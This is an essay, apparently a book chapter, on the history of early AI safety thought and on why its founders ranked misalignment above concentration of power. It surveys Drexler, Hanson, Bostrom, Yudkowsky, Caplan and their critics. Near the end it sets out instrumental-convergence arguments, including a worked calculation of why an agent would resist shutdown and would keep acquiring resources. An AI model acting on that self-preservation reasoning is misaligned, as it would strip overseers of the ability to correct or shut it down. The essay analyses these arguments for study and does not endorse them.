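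Later accounts have tended to repeat Wiener's warning about machines and omit his warning about the rulers who might use them. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the fear of existential risk from AI to cybernetics, but quotes Wiener only on the dominance of machines. The likelier reason early AI safety researchers made so little of these writers seems to be that they did not know their work, though the evidence is slight. Knowing it would not necessarily have changed their priorities, because someone who agreed with Wiener about intelligent slaves could still have put misalignment first.

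## What AI risk writers said about power before 2015

Some early writers on advanced AI only mentioned the danger of concentrated power, while others analysed how it would come about or what might prevent it. A danger becomes a programme of work once someone sets research tasks and people pursue them for years. Misalignment reached that stage around 2001, when Yudkowsky wrote a book-length plan for a "Friendly AI" at his institute. Concentration of power did not get beyond analysis before 2015, although the first writer to analyse it did so fourteen years before the institute existed.

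### Rulers and employers who no longer need people

The engineer K. Eric Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) about nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom. He expected tiny machines called assemblers to make almost anything, including more assemblers, and he expected AI to speed up the design work. In a chapter on the dangers, he warned that the first state to have assemblers could build a decisive military force very quickly. He also worried about how states would treat their own people. Even cruel rulers have had a reason to keep most people alive, because they are useful to the state as workers, future workers or the parents of workers. With assemblers making and moving things, and AI able to replace engineers, administrators and even leaders, a state could prosper while discarding anyone it chose.

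Drexler thought the consequences of a state no longer needing its people would depend on whom the state served. In a democracy, people would no longer have to be bureaucrats or taxpayers, which might not be a bad thing. A state that existed to exploit its people would have no further use for them. He pointed out that totalitarian governments had killed millions of their own citizens even when they still needed labour.

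Kulveit and colleagues repeated much of this argument 39 years later but were less confident about democracies. Drexler classified states by their existing purpose, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think a state's purpose may change once it depends on taxes from machines. Drexler's remedies included keeping democracies in the lead, developing the technology co-operatively and building automatic defences against the new weapons. These might stop a foreign dictator but would do less to stop a domestic one. Drexler also co-founded the Foresight Institute, but it dealt with nanotechnology as a whole.

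*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described a similar loss of bargaining power in economic terms. An upload is a working software model of one person's brain. It can copy itself, and each copy already has the original's skills. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as the copy's life seems worth living. If legal work pays well, the copy can borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. A few uploads who think this way are enough to push lawyers' pay down to the lowest wage any of them will accept. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

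Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since such people would be the most likely to repay. If computers were cheap by the time uploading worked, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

Wiener had also predicted that machines would push wages down, but Hanson was much more optimistic. He expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned a good spread of shares and property could stop working and still get richer. If voters demanded action, he thought politicians should tax uploads rather than ban them, and give the money to those who had lost out. He admitted that political systems have often failed to reach such deals, and that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He opposed delaying uploads because hardware would keep improving,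 which would make the change more sudden and give the first uploads a larger advantage.

Hanson had less to say about force. He asked whether uploads might seize everyone else's property, and compared this to short people rising up one night to kill the tall. He argued that such revolts are rare when the groups live and work together, so the best protection is to let uploads mix with everyone else. He noted that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, but treated this as just another case of cheaper labour. He did not consider what a ruler could do with a million copies of one obedient soldier, although the lenders in his scenario were already selecting people who were pliable.

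### One power over the whole world

In *Existential Risks* (2002), his first survey of the subject, Bostrom gave misalignment and tyranny about the same amount of space. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed about twenty such risks and grouped them by outcome.

"Existential Risks" (Bostrom, 2002) lists badly programmed superintelligence twice. It comes fourth among the "bangs", in which humanity dies out fairly suddenly, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. It appears again among the "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. There it is listed between two dangers that concern power: a takeover by a selfish upload that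 makes itself far more intelligent than everyone else, and a repressive world government, which a small group might form if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals.

Bostrom had plainly thought of people using AI to take over the world. He spent about 240 words on the upload, which has a human being's values and ambitions, and about 110 each on badly programmed superintelligence and the repressive government. He also explained that he listed the risks in each group roughly from most to least probable. Among the causes of shrieks, he put the upload above badly programmed superintelligence, with the repressive government just below that.

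The idea plays a much smaller part in his recommendations. He wanted an international security system and, as a last resort, pre-emptive strikes on countries that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology. He also wanted faster progress in surveillance, which could help enforce such rules, though the same paper lists surveillance among the things that could protect a misguided world government from revolt. He thought traditions that help democracies prosper were worth cultivating, but the paper, which discusses power only briefly, proposes no research on how to stop a small group from choosing a superintelligence's goals.

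An appendix describes a danger that could arise without a ruler. Uploads and machines could reproduce very quickly, so competition would favour those that put everything into growth. Anyone who spent resources on "hobbies", meaning whatever people value that earns them nothing, would fall behind and might die out. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would lose ground to societies that did not. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described two ways this might end. In one, minds hand over their functions to specialised modules until nobody conscious is left. In the other, people remain conscious but do nothing except work. This is an early analysis of structural risk and has much in common with gradual disempowerment.

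Bostrom's solution was to have only one independent agent at the highest level, which he called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) explained that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

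Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races and the competition that squeezes out hobbies. It could also prevent extreme inequality, if people set it up before any state, elite or individual gained a decisive lead in a technology such as superintelligence. The obvious risk is that the singleton turns out badly. When a single country goes wrong, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and freer or richer societies can serve as a model for reform. People living under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and surveillance and mind control might keep it in place for ever. In the note, Bostrom analysed concentrated power as a possible cure as well as a danger.

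Bostrom cited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for the idea of a decisive lead. At least one founder therefore knew a book that made a case similar to Wiener's and Mumford's warnings about rulers, whether or not the founders knew those warnings.

Bostrom also helped publish an argument against his own solution. He and the astronomer Milan Ćirković asked the economist Bryan Caplan to write about totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection they were editing that also includes a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. In a preview on Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao.

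Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked what could make a totalitarian regime last. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his answers, which include better surveillance, control over behaviour and leaders who live much longer. A world government would also help such a regime last, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. In the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one is left. By these figures, which he admitted are guesses, the chance is 250 times higher under a world government than if the number of countries does not fall. He concluded that people who turn to world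 government to prevent a catastrophe may bring about a worse one.

Caplan and Bostrom largely agreed about the mechanism, since Caplan relied on some of the safeguards that Bostrom had said a singleton would remove. The important difference is whether anyone can choose to avoid a singleton. Caplan's advice to keep countries separate makes sense if they must deliberately merge to create one. But if the first group with superintelligence can impose a singleton on everybody else, opposing world government will not prevent it, and asking what the singleton would be like becomes more useful. None of Caplan's mechanisms requires advanced AI, and his chapter did not lead to a research programme on people using advanced AI to seize power.

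### Who chooses the machine's purpose

Anyone who expected a machine to become the singleton had to ask whose purposes it would serve. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* partly to answer this question. He proposed a machine that would serve the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, and that would replace itself or shut down if those wishes were against the arrangement.

Yudkowsky gave seven aims for the proposal, and three concern power. The programmers should not hijack humanity's destiny, people alive today should have no motive to fight over the machine's starting rules, and humankind should remain in charge of its own future. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. They would choose the method for working out what people want but were not supposed to write their own politics or morality into it.

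To defend this, Yudkowsky imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Other people may advise the programmers to listen to Dennis or to ignore him, but Yudkowsky deletes each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. People who cannot ask for the world themselves have little reason to want Dennis to have it. Yudkowsky then imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a safe superintelligence and honestly afraid of making a moral mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in their position. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so the best they can do is tell him to include all of humanity and look beyond his present opinions. Yudkowsky thought he should follow that advice himself.

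The argument works only for builders who care about being fair or fear being wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he asked what the remaining projects would have to fight over if those run by people who want to take over the world were excluded. He did not explain how to exclude them. Such people matter most for the concentration of power, because a company's owner or a head of state might be one of them.

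He thought the case unlikely because, he argued, people careless enough to choose a foolish purpose for an AI would usually get the engineering wrong as well, and their machine would kill everyone whatever they had intended. In his example, terrorists who built a superintelligence would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as well-meaning academics might fill it with tiny smiling faces. He thought the academics were far more likely to build one first, so they were his first concern. He dismissed arguments about politics as a tempting distraction.

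The weak point is the assumption that people who are careful about engineering are also careful about morals. Someone who wants to rule the world could hire careful engineers without telling them what he intends. If alignment turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky expected, more people with bad intentions would succeed. Yudkowsky knew that winning was not enough, and remarked that most successful revolutions go wrong because the winners are not nice. But he thought the hardest part of the work was to build a system whose goals would not automatically lead it to wipe out humanity, and that a designer's intentions would make no difference without a technical solution. The essay therefore analyses power as part of a programme of work on misalignment.

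### Competing to build it first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gave the most precise treatment of rivalry between AI developers. In its model, several teams race to build the first superintelligence. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

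Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team holds back only if *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* exceeds 1. For bitter enemies (*e* = 1) separated by 0.2, this means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

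Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, take fewer risks. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, because the team may already be far ahead or far behind. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1. For two bitter enemies and a *μ* of 2, the risk of disaster is zero. It rises to 33% if each team learns its own ability, and to about 42% if each also learns the other's. Extra competitors also raise the risk, which reaches 60% with five teams even if none knows any team's ability.

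More knowledge doesn't always raise the risk. If *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, two teams run a 78% risk when each knows only its own ability, but 67% when all abilities are public. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows any abilities, including its own. The model also doesn't show that inspections are a bad idea, because inspectors might check how careful the teams are as well as how capable. The teams in the model can't make binding promises about safety, which is usually the purpose of an arms control agreement.

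This is a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because a cautious team may lose to a less careful one, but the harm is still an unsafe AI. The paper analyses competition in detail but barely covers the concentration of power. Who would rule after a safe victory matters only through *e*, as a reason for the other teams to cut corners. If a winner used a perfectly obedient superintelligence to enslave its rivals, that would not count as a disaster in the model.

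### Power in *Superintelligence*

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, he could draw on most of these ideas. The main text has about 260 pages. One chapter of about 26 pages covers multipolar outcomes, in which no single system or group dominates, and roughly nine pages of a later chapter cover races and collaboration, including the results of the race model. Together these make up about 13% of the book, or about 18% if we include the chapter on whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The chapters on what a superintelligence would want, and on how to control it or choose its goals, make up about 37%.

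By the narrower count, the book has nearly three pages on misalignment for every page on competition and power. That looks more balanced than the later safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted, very few of which dealt with coups. But the count overstates the book's coverage of power, because much of the multipolar chapter is about wages, population and the inner lives of uploads, and little of it is about people seizing power.

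The chapter begins with the fall in the number of horses in the United States, from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, because engines had become a cheaper way to do their work. Human workers might lose their economic value in the same way, though unlike horses they can own property. If the economy grew enormously, even a small holding might support its owner in comfort, while people with no capital would depend on charity or the state. Bostrom then returns to the dangers in Hanson's paper and his own 2004 essay, including rapid copying, very low wages and a productive world with nobody left to enjoy it.

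Bostrom also doubted that a multipolar world would stay multipolar. Large organisations usually suffer because their members have their own aims, but copies of one upload might be willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman had developed this idea in a 2010 paper on "superorganisms" for Yudkowsky's institute. He thought such groups might help solve global co-ordination problems, but might also override human values. Bostrom suggested that one superorganism could grow until it controlled everything, or that rival powers could unite by treaty. Either would produce a singleton some time after machine intelligence arrived.

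Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested, for example, that a company could promise to share any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year, with everyone. He wanted developers to make such commitments early, while each still thought it would probably never have to pay. The promise might make losing the race less frightening, which would lower *e* in the race model. But it would cover only a company's profits, and Bostrom did not say who could enforce it against a company that already had a superintelligence.

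## The founders' politics and backgrounds

By 2014, Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had all written about who might gain power from advanced AI. Critics who blame the founders' backgrounds therefore have to explain why people who saw the danger put it second. The best-known critics give quite different reasons, and most of them were writing about the technology elite of the 2010s, which overlaps only slightly with the people who set the first agenda.

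### What people at the top have to fear

Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI, made the simplest argument in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). She named Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among the people whose warnings had attracted millions of dollars, and called their worry a distraction from discrimination by existing software. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". She suggested that the biggest threat to them might be an artificial "apex predator", while people who already faced bias were under threat now. On this argument, people notice the dangers that could affect them, and little in society threatens those at the top.

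As evidence, Crawford points to who was talking about superintelligence and to examples of biased software. She was right about who was talking, at least on LessWrong, where 89% of respondents to a 2012 survey were men and 85% were white. But most affluent white men have never worried about superintelligence, so wealth, race and sex cannot be the whole cause. A better test would compare people of different status who had all heard the same arguments.

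Exposure also explains some kinds of neglect better than others. It fits the neglect of biased sentencing or hiring, which rarely harms the rich, but it explains the neglect of tyranny poorly, because a dictator with an obedient machine army could take a rich person's property as easily as anyone else's. It may better explain the neglect of private power, since a billionaire might expect to share in that power. Crawford did not draw these distinctions. In a later interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, she said that AI is "about power all the way down", which suggests she regards biased software and concentrated power as one subject.

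### Machines that behave like companies

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technologists expect AI to behave the way their own companies do. He began with Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI was behaving as every start-up would like to, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. It never evaluates whether its plan is a good idea, and he wrote that companies don't either, because markets do not reward the people in charge for doing so. Nobody can switch the machine off, just as almost nobody regulated the internet companies.

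Chiang's essay addresses power more directly than Crawford's article does. Chiang worried far more about the market dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence. He found it ironic that people wanted to align AI with human goals after failing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good.

Chiang's evidence is that the companies resemble the imagined machines, but the resemblance has other explanations. A company chasing market share and a machine maximising strawberries both pursue a single measure of success, so they would look alike even if nobody had modelled one on the other. Mark Zuckerberg also counts against Chiang's argument, though Chiang didn't present him as a counterexample. Chiang rejected the idea that technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract the public, because Zuckerberg, who would have gained most from a distraction,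 was complacent about AI. Facebook's motto had been "Move fast and break things", so if technologists projected their own conduct onto machines, Zuckerberg should have been one of the most frightened people in the industry.

Projection fits the founders of AI safety even less well. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky had not built technology companies, and Thiel and Tallinn, who had, contributed mainly as donors. In 1960, when Wiener described machines that pursue the wrong purpose, he was a professor at MIT, far from Silicon Valley.

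Chiang suggested a more modest explanation in passing, that people work on friendly AI because it is more fun to think about than industry regulation, much as it is more fun to plan for a zombie apocalypse than to slow global warming. This requires only that people with a taste for philosophy and programming prefer problems that suit them, with no theory about the founders' unconscious fears. It would also explain how someone could write seriously about tyranny and then go back to working on a machine's goals. But it could explain almost any choice of research topic after the fact.

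### From eugenics to general AI

In the abstract of a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, to the British and American eugenics movement. The abstract appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, Gebru's research institute. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their link to eugenics is transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed.

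*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper. Gebru and Torres read the writings of the movements' leading figures, used investigative reporting to trace money between organisations, and drew on historical scholarship about eugenics. They found that many people belonged to several of the movements at once, that leading members had made discriminatory statements, and that the movements shared an intense interest in IQ. They list Thiel and Tallinn among the billionaires who funded the movements. They also argue that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they release unsafe products, centralise power and avoid accountability.

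The evidence for overlapping membership and shared donors is strong, and several founders of AI safety did come out of transhumanism. But a movement's origins are weaker evidence of what its members will later believe. According to *Transhumanist politics, 1700 to the near future* (Hughes, 2009), J. D. Bernal and J. B. S. Haldane, two of the scientists behind twentieth-century transhumanism, were Marxists who wanted a technocratic state to direct human improvement. Seventy years later, other transhumanists wanted almost no state. Since transhumanists have held such different views, we can't infer much about how a given transhumanist would feel about concentrated power. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these ideologies.

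Their argument is mainly about why people want to build AGI. It explains why early safety researchers put misalignment first only with a further step. One of at least two possible steps is that people who intend to build a superintelligence have a motive not to dwell on the power it would give them. Yudkowsky started his institute to build one, but in 2004 he listed a takeover by his own programmers among the things his proposal had to prevent, so the motive did not stop him from raising the problem.

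The other possible explanation starts from the founders' interest in IQ. People who think intelligence is the main source of power will see the greatest danger in whatever is most intelligent, and will be less interested in armies, laws and money. Gebru and Torres cite the interest in IQ as evidence of a debt to eugenics and do not make this argument. But it fits the founders' writing quite well, and it would apply equally to someone with no connection to eugenics.

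The charge about the language of safety mostly concerns companies that emerged after the founding period. It may fairly describe how a company uses the field's ideas, but that use resulted from the early agenda and cannot have caused it.

### What the Extropians believed

None of these critics relies mainly on party politics, but others point to the libertarianism of the circles in which AI safety began. The best evidence comes from the Extropians, a mostly American group of transhumanists. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, describes how they gathered around a journal that the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988 and an email list that began in 1991. Drexler spoke at their first conference. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) called Hanson chief among their thinkers, and Yudkowsky often contributed to the list later in the decade.

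The group stated its politics openly. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, wrote that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which independent agents share power and the market co-ordinates their plans. His reading list included the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist David Friedman, who argued that markets could supply even law and policing. The later version (More, 1998) was milder in tone. He no longer listed democracy among the things to leave behind, and he opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and wanted legislators and law enforcers to obey the same rules as everyone else.

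In a poll of the email list in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. More than 80% were men, and more than half were under 30. Most expected the Singularity, a sudden transformation of human life by technology such as superhuman AI.

The Extropians had the politics that critics have in mind and expected enormous changes from technology, but most of them did not fear misaligned AI. According to Hughes, members of the list usually dismissed talk of catastrophe, either because they thought the problems would be easy to fix or because they thought the rewards justified the risk. Libertarian politics and belief in a Singularity were therefore not enough to produce the founders' priorities. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had to depart from the prevailing Extropian view before they could found a field about the dangers.

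Bostrom departed from their politics as well. In 1997 he organised the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to social democrats as well as libertarians. Its founding declaration warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life, and called for a social order in which responsible decisions could be carried out. An accompanying document said that if new technologies made inequality unacceptable, a society could raise taxes and provide services for free.

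Surveys of the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007 found about two on the left for every conservative or libertarian. In his 2009 essay, Hughes put 40% to 50% of transhumanists on the left and only a quarter on the economic right. He also thought work on catastrophic risk had helped reduce the influence of the anti-state right by drawing transhumanists into questions of regulation and security. If so, the choice of topic was changing the group's politics, the reverse of what critics propose.

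Hughes was a social democrat who wanted transhumanism to move toward his politics, and a reviewer complained in the libertarian magazine Reason (*Trans-Human Expressway*) that he was trying to graft old-fashioned left-wing ideology onto it. His interpretation therefore deserves some suspicion. The Extropian poll is less open to this objection, although its respondents had chosen to take part.

### How libertarian was LessWrong?

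LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of misalignment took place, surveyed its own readers. In the 2009 survey, which the site published as *Survey Results*, 160 of the 166 respondents were men. By the *2011 Survey Results* there were 1,090 respondents, of whom 89% were men. These are the main answers on politics from three of the surveys:

| Year | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic |
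|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30% | 36% | 28% |
| 2014 | about 1,500 | 25% | 28% | 39% |

Libertarians were by far the most over-represented group compared with the general public, but they were never a majority, and their share fell by almost half in five years. The site grew so much that newcomers probably account for most of the fall. Conservatives made up 4% in 2009 and 3% in 2012.

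The figures depend on which labels respondents could choose. When the 2012 survey asked about politics a second time with different options, the libertarian share dropped from 30% to 23.5%. But an analysis of 822 answers to one of the early surveys found that people more deeply involved in the site were more likely to be libertarians and less likely to be socialists, so the regulars who shaped the discussion may have been more libertarian than the table suggests.

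In the 2012 survey, about 38% of respondents worked in or studied computing, and another 23% were in mathematics, engineering or physics. Finance and economics together had 5.5%, law had 1.8% and the remaining social sciences had 2%. LessWrong therefore had very few lawyers or political scientists, who spend much of their training on how institutions restrain powerful people. This imbalance was much larger and more lasting than the libertarian one, so if backgrounds shaped the agenda, training is a more likely cause than politics. But the survey describes readers, who were not necessarily founders, and it cannot show whether their training made them ignore power or whether a site about reasoning and AI attracted programmers.

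The founders are harder to classify. In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky discussed Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell products regulators had banned. He agreed that there were excellent arguments for the shops, but insisted that some poor and honest customer would buy something poisonous and die, and that supporters should admit this instead of pretending the customer deserved it. He was plainly sympathetic to a libertarian policy and unusually frank about its harms. But his view on consumer protection is weak evidence of how he would rank the danger of a robot army against that of a misaligned machine, and he generally advised readers to keep party politics out of their discussions.

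Thiel is the clearest libertarian on the list of founders. He funded plans to build self-governing settlements at sea, and in 2012 he was the main donor to a political committee supporting Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican, for president. He was also the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute for some years. His funding might have made researchers reluctant to study the power of billionaires, and it may have helped the agenda survive, but he did not choose the agenda. Yudkowsky had already written his plan for Friendly AI and his essay on coherent extrapolated volition when Thiel began giving in the mid-2000s.

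### Which way the politics should push

Libertarian politics centers on distrust of rulers, so one might expect a thoroughly libertarian circle to worry more than most people about concentrated power. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, a post to the Extropian list, Rongey (1996) remarked that it was in the members' nature "to react against a centralized authority".

The early texts give some support to the idea that libertarian politics drew writers' attention to power. Caplan and Hanson were both market-minded economists. Caplan wrote about lasting totalitarianism, and Hanson wrote about a world of many competing uploads. If the more libertarian writers did think harder about power than their colleagues, then politics had the opposite effect from the one the critics' argument requires. However, two people are very little evidence, and their training as economists may explain their choice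 of subject better than their politics does.

Critics can reply, with some justification, that libertarians watch the state and overlook private firms. Max More thought that the free market decentralises power, and he accepted rigid hierarchies inside companies as long as people were free to leave. Caplan's chapter was about governments. Hanson treated the lenders' preference for pliable uploads as an ordinary result of competition. None of them asked what would happen if a company became powerful enough to act as a government.

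Other founders came close to asking whether a private organisation might take power. Yudkowsky worried about the programmers at his own organisation, which was private. The small group behind Bostrom's repressive world government could be a company as easily as a ministry. More's principle also gives libertarians a reason to object to a company that dominated the whole world, since nobody would be free to leave it.

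The reply also doesn't explain why early AI safety neglected state power. If the founders had focused on the state and overlooked companies, early AI safety should contain plenty of work on governments using AI against their citizens, but it contains little sustained work on either governments or companies. Drexler had described a state that no longer needs its people in *Engines of Creation*, which was on More's reading list. The Extropians therefore had an argument about state power that suited their politics, but neither they nor the founders turned it into a research programme.

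Hughes suggested a better explanation, which is that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it would arrive without collective action. People who expect little from politics may be terrified of tyranny and still think that building the right machine is the only useful response. On this account, libertarianism affected which remedies the founders took seriously more than which dangers they noticed. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition fits this account, because he tried to settle who should rule the world by specifying how to choose a machine's goals.

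Bostrom doesn't fit the libertarian explanation. He considered surveillance and world government as remedies, which few libertarians would accept, yet he too gave far more of *Superintelligence* to a machine's goals than to competition and power. The Singularity also appealed to people who weren't libertarians. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, from IEET, a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded, reports a survey in which 58% of radical leftists supported Singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. IEET attributes this to the revolutionary left's long-standing attraction to the idea of a sudden break with the existing order.

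Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, supplied much of AI safety's money and staff after 2014. In the movement's 2019 survey of about 2,500 people, roughly seven in ten placed themselves on the left or centre left and only a few per cent on the right or centre right. Libertarians were a small minority. Effective altruists continued to put misalignment well ahead of concentrated power, so the priority did not need libertarian politics to persist. They may have inherited it from the founders, or found the founders' arguments convincing for the same reasons the founders did.

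## The theory of the single rational agent

The founders based their idea of an advanced AI on decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. The theory describes an agent that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. If such an agent is capable enough and still does harm, the fault probably lies in its goals. It is harder to say whether the theory also led the founders away from questions about power, because other scholars have used it to study bargaining, rivalry and war.

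### From choices to machines

A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, it multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it, and adds up the results. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where *P* is probability and *U* is utility. For example, a bet that gives 50 units of utility with a probability of 30%, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 15. The agent prefers it to a guaranteed 10 units but not to a guaranteed 20.

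The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid the modern foundation for this idea in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The theorem doesn't limit what the agent values, so a saint, a miser and a machine for counting grains of sand can all meet the conditions.

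This kind of agent needs to know the probabilities. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described one that learns them. His model, AIXI, takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and repeats. It treats everything outside itself as the output of an unknown computer program and considers every program that fits what it has observed. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more.

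Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and the longer one predicts 0, the expected reward for pulling it is 0.8. AIXI makes this kind of calculation for every sequence of actions it could take, then picks the next action with the highest expected total reward over its lifetime.

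Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could finish the calculation. Hutter also designed a limited version that considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*, but it needs time in proportion to *t* × 2ˡ, which for programs of 100 bits is about 10³⁰ times *t*. He offered the full model as a standard for judging practical systems. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) traced the model's roots to von Neumann's work on decisions and to theories of prediction and control from the 1950s and 1960s. The most complete theory of a single rational machine therefore grew out of older academic work, and it appeared in the same year that Yudkowsky founded his institute.

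### Why almost any goal is a reason to resist shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. Such a system would try to improve itself, stop anyone from changing its goals, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) restates the argument and explains that systems would seek resources because most goals require physical and computing resources, and having more of them usually allows better results.

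A simple calculation shows why an agent would resist shutdown even without a fear of death. Suppose it will produce 10 more units of whatever it values if it accepts shutdown, perhaps by finishing one last job. If it resists, it has a 90% chance of staying on and producing 100 units, and a 10% chance of producing none. Resisting has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 units, compared with 10 for accepting, so it resists. It would do so as long as its chance of success was above 10%. The units could be paperclips, cured patients or games of chess, the example in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

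The result depends on the size of the numbers. If the agent's task is nearly over, so that staying on would also produce only 10 units, resisting is worth 9 and the agent accepts. The argument applies best to agents with large, open-ended goals.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the case into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be wise or kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The aims he listed were survival, resources, better technology, better reasoning and keeping one's present goals.

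Bostrom also argued that a modest-looking goal may not limit an agent. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specification, so another check slightly raises the expected utility. If the machine gives up nothing to get resources and has no better use for them, it will keep acquiring more to keep checking.

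*AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's argument and separates the claim that an AI could end up with these drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim. That was enough to justify research, since a machine that might resist its operators is dangerous even if most machines would not resist.

The argument does not rely on anyone's politics, and at least one outsider had come close to it. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, warned that a small design accident could lead self-improving machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. But most people who used rational agents in their work did not draw this conclusion. Omohundro recalled that some members of his audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. The founders shared the theory of the rational agent with much of computer science and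 economics, but they differed in treating it as a forecast of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

### When the agent obeys

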